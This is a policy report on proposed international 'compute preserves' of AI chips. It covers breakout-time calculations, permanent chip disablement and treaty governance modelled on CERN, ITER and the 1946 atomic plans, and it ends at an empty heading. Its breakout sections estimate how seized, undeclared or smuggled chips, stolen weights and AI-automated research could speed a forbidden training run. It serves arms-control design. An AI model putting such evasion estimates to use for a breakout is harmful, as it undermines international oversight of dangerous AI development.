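# Internationally Governed Compute Preserves for Science: Design, Neutral Hosting and Permanent Chip Disablement

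## What a scientific compute preserve is and where the idea comes from

A scientific compute preserve is a proposed research facility where several states would jointly keep a limited stock of AI chips running for approved science, while an international agreement restricts or removes such chips everywhere else. AI chips are processors specialised for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Nobody has built a preserve or published a design under that name, so any account of how one would work has to draw on proposals for its separate parts.

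Negotiators of any agreement to halt or slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, have to decide what happens to the chips that already exist. If the chips stay where they are, each government has to make sure the others are not using theirs for forbidden training. If states destroy or lock up all the chips, they also end work that nobody meant to stop, because a chip that can train a chatbot can also train a model that predicts protein structures or the weather. A preserve is a compromise in which most chips go out of service and a few keep running in a place from which no single government could easily take them.

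Such a facility needs a limited stock of chips, a neutral site and a means of incapacitation. The stock has to be small enough that someone who seized every chip would still need a long time to build anything the agreement forbids. The site is in one country, the host state, which ideally has no frontier AI programme of its own. The member states, which jointly own or govern the preserve, send international staff, the monitors, to watch the chips. Incapacitation means making the chips permanently unusable, by electronic or physical means, so that a host government that takes the building by force cannot use them. A shutdown, which stops the chips reversibly, is weaker because whoever seized them would have a strong incentive to find a way to switch them back on.

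No method of disabling chips is certain to reach every one, so a preserve's design has to account for the surviving share, the fraction of chips that still work after the attempt. If a preserve holds 10,000 chips and the surviving share is 10%, a captor gets 1,000 working chips, the same number as from a preserve of 1,000 chips with none disabled. The size of the preserve and the reliability of the disabling method therefore have to be decided together.

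### Chips, FLOP and breakout

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, over and over, until its output improves. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One FLOP is one such arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the total FLOP used measures the size of a training run. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and half of that is a good result in practice. At half speed, one chip would need about 250 years to train DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand chips would need about three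 months.

Those thousand chips have to work as one machine. Each handles a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must combine their results before each new step. Over slow links they would be idle most of the time, so developers usually pack them close together and join them with very fast cables. Training across distant sites is possible but slower.

This is why proposals for controlling AI often start with hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the chips are highly specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and governments can restrict access to them. An algorithm, by contrast, fits on a memory stick. On this view, governments can be confident that no dangerous covert project exists if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. The paper also cautions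 that the kinds of hardware suitable for AI development may change.

Chips differ in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent measures a chip's computing power relative to that of Nvidia's H100. The later B200 is a little more than twice as fast, so it counts as a little more than two. The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect how well a cluster trains large models.

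The word "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. Here, a breakout is a state's open or secret move to use AI chips for development that the agreement forbids, and breakout time runs from the start of that move until the state reaches the forbidden capability. The state could use chips seized from the preserve as well as undeclared chips hidden from the agreement's inspectors. The preserve's designers can limit only what the seized chips contribute.

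Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the breakout time for covert data centres among its unanswered questions, along with whether states need to centralise their chip clusters, domestically or internationally, to prevent smuggling and illicit use. A compute preserve would be one way to centralise them internationally.

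### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants states to stop the race to artificial superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their November 2025 paper includes the full text of an example agreement. Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks during a halt that might last decades.

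The draft centers on two limits on the size of training runs, a Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP and a Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone may train below the lower limit without permission. Runs between the two limits need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and runs above the upper limit are illegal. To make the limits enforceable, the draft also prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single standard server with eight B200s would exceed the allowance.

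The figures below express the limits as time, assuming H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed. Switching to the faster 8-bit format could roughly halve these times.

| Size of training run | Rule above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two weeks | About six hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | About four years | About three weeks |

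A group with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need years to reach the size of run that the draft bans, which is the purpose of the cap. But it would need only two weeks to reach the size that requires approval, so it could carry out small runs unlawfully with no inspector present. The draft evidently allows this gap. Designers of a preserve would have to decide whether to allow it too, because a research programme inside the preserve means little if anyone can do the same work outside it.

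Intelligence agencies and police forces would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (inspections at sites that another party finds suspicious). The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the declared chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later take over part of the inspectors' work, but that is some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, describes international compute proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. It finds that they depend on tools, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, that do not yet exist in a form fit for enforcing a treaty.

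Scher and colleagues argue that limits on chips and FLOP are not enough on their own, because algorithms improve. They cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a lawful training run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 about fifteen months after that model's release. Single inventions can have a larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. This matters a good deal for a preserve, because its purpose is research. Five years of threefold annual improvement would make a fixed stock of chips about 240 times as effective for training.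 Reviewers would have to consider what a project might discover as well as how much computing it requests.

The draft supplies much of what a preserve needs: declared sites with inspectors, a count of the chips outside them, and an approval step for medium-sized research. But its purpose is different. It lets existing chips keep running existing AI models, so the monitored stock would remain very large. The draft acknowledges that keeping these chips may make breakout time too short, whereas decommissioning them and their supply chain might extend it to a decade or more. It adopts the more permissive option as a tradeoff, relying on verification and the will to enforce. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also commits its parties to seek to preserve access to the benefits of AI. A preserve would keep only the benefits to science, using far fewer chips.

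Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time of writing. They also wrote that the political will did not exist, and proposed building up to the full agreement in stages.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The other main source for parts of the idea is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the group's launch post, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

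Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, summarised the plan in four principles in an interview recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. First, states would gain time by forbidding a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Second, companies would publish what happens in their research data centres. Third, many companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. Fourth, progress would stay reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, nobody could race faster than before the deal began.

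Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes how the two governments would bring chips under joint control. They first take over the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design them and so few factories make them. They then locate existing chips from customer records and the size of the data centres, and move the chips to licensed sites that each side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would catch 98.5% of existing chips.

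The planners are relatively unworried about the missing 1.5% of chips, because they calculate that a covert project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argues that secret projects would lose to the open ones, which would have far more computing power and keep advancing. That may well be right for Plan A, but it applies poorly to an agreement that halts frontier development altogether, because there would be no open project to outpace the secret one. The missing 1.5% is also a lot of chips. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, it amounts to 15,000, enough to pass the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Strict Threshold in under two days. A preserve would operate under such a halt, so its designers cannot be as relaxed about undeclared chips as Plan A's planners are.

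Scientific compute preserves can borrow the idea of reversibility from Plan A, under which the world keeps building data centres for years after the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal breaks down, the accumulated chips could feed a much faster intelligence explosion than the one the deal postponed. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps a month away in 2033. Plan A would therefore make the new computing power destructible, by using chips that stop working unless the rival government keeps sending them a code, by placing data centres in third countries, or both. The group calls the resulting standoff mutually assured compute destruction.

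A preserve would need a stricter standard than Plan A, which aims to destroy only what the parties built after the deal, returning everyone to where they started. A preserve's whole stock of chips must be destructible, since the agreement has already removed or restricted chips elsewhere. A chip that stops when a code fails to arrive has also only been shut down, in the sense defined above, unless the missing code triggers lasting damage.

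Plan A gives little detail on who makes decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, argues that the plan contains only half of a deal because it covers in detail how to make computing visible and destructible but includes no decision procedures. A facility that must approve or reject research proposals every month would need such procedures for most of its daily work.

The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. He also came to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then bring China in.

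### US-China talks on AI in late 2026

Both proposals begin with a bargain between Washington and Beijing, but no such treaty is under negotiation. Around their summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese wording side by side. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, throughout, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The summit produced no binding agreement, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, and Trump spoke of leaving AI regulation "exactly where it is". The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI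 safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before that meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A preserve might meet that objection better than a managed race would, because neither country would keep a large stock of chips, but the United States, which has more chips, would have to give up more of them.

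## How many chips to keep: breakout time and the option of keeping none

A larger preserve can do more science, but it also gives anyone who seizes it a faster route to a forbidden model. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how fast:

T = C / (s × N × p × u)

T is the breakout time in seconds, and C is the total FLOP needed to train the forbidden model. N is the number of chips in the preserve and s is the surviving share, so a captor can use s × N chips. Each chip has a peak speed of p FLOP per second, and the utilisation u is the fraction of that speed that chips reach in practice.

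### Breakout times for preserves of different sizes

The calculations assume the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.4, so each working chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At a utilisation of 0.5, every time below would be a fifth shorter. The usual stand-in for C is the compute used in the largest training run so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lists it as the largest known run.

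One chip would need about 14.5 million days for a run of that size. A captor with 10,000 working chips would need about 1,450 days, or four years, and one with 100,000 would need about 145 days. If the monitors disabled 95% of the 100,000 chips, the captor would have 5,000 left and need about 2,900 days. A large preserve with a reliable way of disabling its chips can therefore be safer than a small one without it. The 95% figure is an assumption, and engineers would have to show that they can achieve it.

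Epoch AI's estimates now include a bigger run. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026), an Italian article on a New York Times graphic that uses those estimates, gives nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the order of magnitude looks right. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each worth roughly two H100s. By the formula, 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about five months for 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a plausible length for a training run.

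The table gives rounded breakout times in days for both values of C. Its last three rows account for undeclared chips and better algorithms.

| Chips available to the captor | C = 5 × 10²⁶ | C = 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, all working | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| 100,000, all working | 145 | 290 |
| 100,000, of which 5% survive | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| 10,000 working, plus 5,000 undeclared | 965 | 1,930 |
| 10,000 working, with algorithms three times as efficient | 480 | 965 |
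| 10,000 working, plus 5,000 undeclared, with algorithms three times as efficient | 320 | 640 |

The right-hand column can mislead because it makes every preserve look twice as safe, even though OpenAI's decision to train a bigger model did not make seized chips less dangerous. The formula should use the FLOP that the forbidden capability would need, which nobody knows. Breakout times are also far shorter under an agreement that sets a lower limit on training. With 10,000 chips, a captor would need about three days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans training.

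Even the size of past runs is uncertain, because AI companies seldom publish it. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that half of all models have no estimate. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were 30 times too high, a captor with 10,000 chips could repeat the run in a little over three months instead of eight years.

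Training in the faster 8-bit format would cut the training time from 1,450 days to about 730. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed in that format as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second.

### Undeclared chips and better algorithms

If a state that seizes a preserve also has H undeclared chips, it has s × N + H working chips in total. The monitors can lower s but not H. Adding 5,000 undeclared chips to a preserve of 10,000 cuts the breakout time from about 1,450 days to 965.

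Whether 5,000 is a reasonable number of chips depends partly on how noticeable it would be to run that many. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that argues for a halt, considers chips inside a mountain. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker, has diesel generators that could probably power about 10,000 of the most advanced chips. Running them continuously would take about one tank truck of fuel a day. The page treats such deliveries as noticeable. That is surely right for 200,000 chips, which would need twenty trucks a day, but 5,000 chips would need only one truck every other day, a much less obvious sign at a military base.

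Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That sum would buy 100,000 H100s at about $30,000 each. Getting chips past export controls is a different task from hiding them from inspectors for years, and some of those chips may be in data centres that inspectors would easily find. Still, 5,000 hidden chips is hardly a pessimistic assumption.

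Better algorithms reduce C. If algorithmic efficiency triples, the same model needs a third of the FLOP, and the 10,000-chip preserve's breakout time falls from 1,450 days to 480, or to 320 with the undeclared chips as well. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, efficiency triples in a year. An agreement that restricts research on algorithms should slow this trend, but a government that had already broken the agreement would have no reason to follow that restriction.

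A captor might even finish sooner by waiting. Suppose efficiency keeps improving threefold each year and the captor cannot change methods in the middle of a run. With 10,000 chips, it would do best to spend about sixteen months on research before it starts training. The whole effort would take roughly 820 days, much less than if it had started training on the first day with the old methods. The actual breakout time can therefore be shorter than an estimate based on the methods available at the start.

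### How much time the member states need

A breakout time is long enough if it exceeds the total time member states need to detect the breakout, decide what to do and carry out their response. Suppose a covert diversion goes unnoticed for three months, governments argue for another three, and sanctions or a military operation take six more to work. The breakout time then has to be more than a year. A preserve of 10,000 chips passes that test with three years to spare in the first row of the table, but fails it in the last row if C is 5 × 10²⁶.

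If soldiers drive through the gate, detection takes minutes, which leaves nearly all the breakout time to decide and respond. Secret misuse leaves less time, and so does a breakout that begins elsewhere. A state with undeclared chips could start training on them long before it touched the preserve, so part of the work would be done by the time anyone raised an alarm.

### What the formula leaves out

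The formula describes a captor who trains a model from nothing. In 2026 a captor has easier options, because capable models already exist.

One is to run those models on the seized chips and use them for AI research. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and developers already use their models to write code, tune systems and try out ideas for the next generation. In August 2025 the draft treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It said that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much in this way. That assessment is already dated. Stewart, for instance, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Successful research of this kind lowers C in the formula during the breakout period, and nobody has a good estimate of how quickly a few thousand chips could lower it.

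Counting in H100-equivalents understates this danger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, newer chips are better at running models than their FLOP ratings suggest, so a preserve with 10,000 H100-equivalents of old chips may be safer than one with 10,000 H100-equivalents of new chips.

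A captor could also start from stolen weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain nearly everything the training produced, so a captor with a copy can skip the original run and do only any further training. If the further training took a tenth of the original FLOP, a captor with 10,000 chips would need 145 days instead of 1,450, the same gain as seizing ten times as many chips. Guards at the preserve cannot prevent the theft, because it may happen at a company's data centre years before the seizure.

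The formula also leaves out things that would slow a captor down. Developers run many experiments before a large training run, and some runs fail. The captor would also need spare parts, steady electricity, engineers who can run a large cluster, and fast links between the chips, which the preserve's designers might have deliberately left out. These obstacles could add months. They matter less to someone who only wants to run a stolen model, since many copies can work side by side without fast links between them. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting how long a breakout would take.

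### Breakout time in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Negotiators have built an agreement around breakout time before. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal between Iran, the United States, five other powers and the European Union, aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran was two to three months away.

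Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope U-235, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium it can feed into them. The deal limited all of these. Iran could enrich with about 5,000 old-model centrifuges, out of some 19,000 it had installed, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%.

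Centrifuges correspond to N and p in the formula for chips. The stock of enriched uranium corresponds to stolen or existing weights, because both are work already done. Enriching uranium to even a few per cent takes well over half of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so negotiators could not just count centrifuges. Likewise, a limit on a preserve's chips gives a predictable breakout time only if something also limits the models that a captor could start from.

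The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and the deal later collapsed. The causes were mainly political, so the collapse is weak evidence against setting limits by breakout time, though it does suggest that well-calculated limits are not enough to keep an agreement in force.

### The September 2026 proposal for AI

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, applies the breakout-time approach used with Iran to an AI pause. It would limit the capability of permitted models and the number of permitted chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach a dangerous level of capability. It defines that level as fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. Most other plans for a pause pick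 a level of capability that is not dangerous in itself and forbid anything beyond it.

The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of one year, and the proposal aims for a longer one for AI because AI progress is harder to predict. A better AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model may therefore go faster than the fifth before it. The proposal seeks a true breakout time of at least one year, a figure it describes as somewhat arbitrary, so that slow institutions can react. If the true time turned out to be a third of the target, a three-year target would still leave an acceptable one year, but a one-year target would leave only four months, which would be too short.

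In both examples the estimate is too long by a factor of three. One year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would be enough to cause an error that large, and Ritchie's factor of 30 for estimates of training runs is ten times larger. A margin of two to three years is not wide given how little anyone knows about C, though it may be by the standards of arms control.

The proposal lets negotiators permit stronger models in exchange for fewer chips. A pause that permitted GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permitted twice as many chips but only Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier and weaker model. It leans towards destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Destroying them can set a captor back only as far as the best model whose weights are already public, since anyone may have a copy. The proposal estimates that public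 models are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and that fully autonomous self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace. A developer who started from the best public model and matched the whole industry's pace would therefore need about 18 to 32 months to reach it. A captor with a few thousand chips should be much slower.

The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body overseeing the pause could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model or lower the number of chips that anyone may hold. A preserve's stock may therefore have to shrink during its lifetime. If training became three times as efficient, the number of chips a captor would be left with would have to fall to a third to keep the breakout time the same.

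The formula can also be solved for the number of chips that a target breakout time allows. With C at 5 × 10²⁶, a target of three years allows the captor about 13,200 working chips. If 5,000 of those are undeclared, 8,200 can come from the preserve. After a threefold gain in efficiency, the permitted total falls to 4,400, fewer than the undeclared chips alone, so no preserve of any size would meet the target. With the same gain, a two-year target would still allow about 1,600 working chips from the preserve. The preserve could then hold 1,600 chips with no means of disabling them, or 32,000 if the monitors could be relied on to leave only 5% working.

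### Whether to keep any chips

Some people conclude that the safest number is zero. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued in April 2026 for systematically dismantling the supply chain for AI chips: the chips, the factories that make the most advanced ones, and, if necessary, the industries behind those factories. He presents this as a way to avoid a bad choice between governments that watch everything people do with computers and a world where anyone can obtain dangerous AI, since there would be much less to watch if the hardware were gone.

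Krueger's case rests on how few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and those machines depend on lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments could buy out these companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unaccounted chips. They might also have to monitor former industry workers. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. One reader objected that TSMC makes chips for those products too, so it is unclear how much of the company would have to close. *If Anyone Builds It* is more hopeful, and expects that inspectors could let ordinary chip production continue while making sure that no factory made AI chips.

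Closing the factories matters even if a preserve keeps its chips. N is fixed in the formula, which is true only if a captor cannot buy or make more chips. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that rebuilding the supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, and its treaty notes add that the attempt would be conspicuous. Closing the factories would also leave scientists with no replacements as their chips wore out, unless the member states stored spares, which would count towards N.

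Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a narrower deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reached an agreed level of capability. Destruction is easier to verify than limits on use, because an inspector can see that a chip is scrap, whereas a working chip looks much the same whether it is folding proteins or training a forbidden model. Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, since it would leave chips available for safety research or ordinary business. But he argues that the cruder deal may be achievable even if the comprehensive one is not.

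There is disagreement about how much harder it is to check how chips are used than to check that they have been destroyed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log what they do with their chips and submit the logs to audits. They find their basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even against companies determined to evade it. If that is right, audits of use would be nearly as accurate as chip counts under optimistic assumptions. An error of 6% is still too large when companies across the industry keep millions of chips, but it could be acceptable for a small preserve. In a preserve of 10,000 chips, it would amount to 600 chips, which would need more than sixty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

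The main objection to destroying every chip is economic. Greenblatt's proposal can be compared to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, cut their nuclear arsenals. But even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, whereas surplus warheads have no economic use except as a source of uranium for power stations. Scher and colleagues' draft and the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It both keep some chips. The notes' reason is that a longer breakout time is not clearly worth the loss of every AI chip.

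Keeping no chips also adds less safety if undeclared chips exist. With C at 5 × 10²⁶ and 5,000 undeclared chips, breakout would take about 2,900 days without a preserve. If 5% of the chips in a 10,000-chip preserve survived a seizure, they would add 500 chips and shorten the breakout time to about 2,600 days. If the monitors failed to disable any, it would fall to 965 days. The argument for keeping none is therefore strong if disabling the chips is unreliable and fairly weak if it works, at least for a preserve of this size. It also depends on how many chips the inspectors have missed, which could be much more than 5,000.

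### Errors in counting chips

Suppose two rivals agree to destroy 90% of their chips, but one has hidden 5% of its stock from the count. It ends up with 15% instead of the agreed 10%, or 1.5 times the intended amount. Hiding the same share matters more when the cut is deeper. If the agreement had left 1%, the hidden chips would raise that to 6%, six times the intended amount. A preserve would be part of an agreement with very deep cuts, so it needs a more accurate count than a modest reduction would.

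On an optimistic view, intelligence agencies could estimate a rival's chip stock to within 5%, because serious concealment will start late and most chips will have ordinary business records. Public estimates are much rougher. The research firm SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50% on how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025. Governments can learn things that analysts cannot, but China and the United States might reasonably distrust production records compiled by each other's companies.

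Inspectors would also have to find and count the chips used outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest serves many more users.

The same percentage error leaves the two leading powers with very different numbers of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, missing 5% of each country's chips would leave 36,000 in the United States and 5,000 in China. The 36,000 in the United States could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 400 days. The world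 has far more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000.

At that scale, a counting error of a few per cent would leave more chips hidden than a preserve of 10,000 would hold. Governments that want the option of a preserve would do well to start tracking chips before they negotiate, while owners still have little reason to hide them.

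## Ownership, voting and the approval of research

Governments that agree on a number of chips still have to decide who owns them and who may use them. They would do this in the preserve's founding treaty, its charter, which has to keep working even when the United States and China each suspect the other of wanting the chips for itself.

### What the charter has to settle

The safest owner of the chips is the preserve itself, set up as an international organisation that can hold property in its own name. If member states kept title to the chips they supplied, a state that left could ask for its property back. The preserve should also own its spares and scrap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. The agreement also requires 14 days' notice and approval from its technical body before anyone moves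 chips.

Funding the preserve is a relatively small problem. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each. With cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, which would cost about $12 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, spends over a billion Swiss francs every year. Either the United States or China could pay for the whole preserve, but a sole payer would have leverage over salaries and repairs, so the charter should divide the cost among members. It should also let the old budget continue when members cannot agree on a new one. Otherwise, one member could stop the monitors' pay by withholding its vote.

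A withdrawing state should get only money, not chips, unpublished training code or the weights of any model in the preserve's custody. If it had paid for 40% of the chips, the other states would owe it at most $120 million, and less each year as the chips aged. Its scientists would still take home what they had learned, which no charter can prevent.

The draft agreement has a usable rule for staff. The United States and China jointly appoint a Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the appointee. Because their council acts only by consensus, neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone.

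### CERN, ITER and the 1946 plans for atomic energy

Under the 1953 convention that founded CERN, each member state has one vote in the governing Council, however much it pays. Contributions are based on national income. A simple majority decides most questions, but appointing the Director-General requires the votes of two-thirds of the members. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN does no military work and must publish its results or make them generally available.

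In a preserve with twenty members and CERN's voting rules, the United States and China would have two of the twenty votes, and the other members could approve a training run that both considered dangerous. CERN's members can accept majority voting because the worst result of a bad vote is a wasted detector. CERN's duty to publish would also suit a preserve poorly, since some results would help anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model. If CERN dissolves, its members divide what is left in proportion to what they paid. A preserve that copied this clause would hand out AI chips to its members when it dissolved, so its charter would have to require that the chips be destroyed first.

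The United States and China already govern one laboratory together, ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its 2006 agreement has seven members: the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European side pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by building components and shipping them to the site. Some decisions, including the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members, must be unanimous. On most others, the members seek consensus and, if they can't reach it, hold a vote weighted by contribution. After ten years, any member except the host may withdraw, but it still owes its share of the construction cost.

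Unanimity suits two powers that distrust each other, because neither can be outvoted on a matter it cares about. It is also slow. ITER's members once hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but the 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034. Engineering problems caused much of that delay, as did fitting together parts that the seven members had made separately. Contributions in kind would cause a worse problem than delay for a preserve, because if American firms supplied the chips and Chinese firms the network, each side would suspect hidden functions in the other's equipment. Members would do better to pay in cash, pick chips at random from ordinary production, and let both sides take some apart.

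The third model was never put into practice. In March 1946 a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a plan for a committee led by Dean Acheson of the US State Department. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations could do safer work under licence. The board doubted that inspection could succeed while governments owned the dangerous plants, because inspectors would have to prove what an owner intended. If the Authority alone could lawfully own such plants, any plant in other hands would itself be a violation. The board also wanted the Authority to do research, so that its staff would recognise new dangers.

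A preserve would apply this reasoning to chips. If an agreement removed large clusters everywhere else, inspectors who found one outside the preserve would not need to work out what it was for. The report counted some activities as safe partly on the expectation that "denatured" nuclear material would be unfit for bombs, which proved too optimistic. A charter that sorts AI research into safe and dangerous kinds could contain a similar mistake, so it needs a quick way to reclassify research.

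Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

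China, which has far fewer AI chips than the United States, is now nearer to the Soviet position. It is unlikely to accept an owner that America's friends could control, or a timetable that lets the United States give up its chips last. The United States is also unlikely to let a majority of other states decide what China may train. Both would probably insist on a veto.

The draft agreement gives them a veto, since each member of its Executive Council can block the technical body's decisions. A deadlock over approving research is fairly harmless, because the experiment just does not happen. The greater risk is retaliation, with each side blocking the other's scientists. A charter could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons, limiting vetoes to questions of risk, and hiding applicants' nationality from the reviewers. Other members could then vote, with one vote per state, on which of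 the acceptable projects deserve computing time. This arrangement combines the Authority's ownership, ITER's unanimity and CERN's equal voting, and uses each where it does the least harm. The power to destroy the chips needs separate rules, because a deadlock over that decision would help whoever had captured them.

### Current proposals for a joint agency or facility

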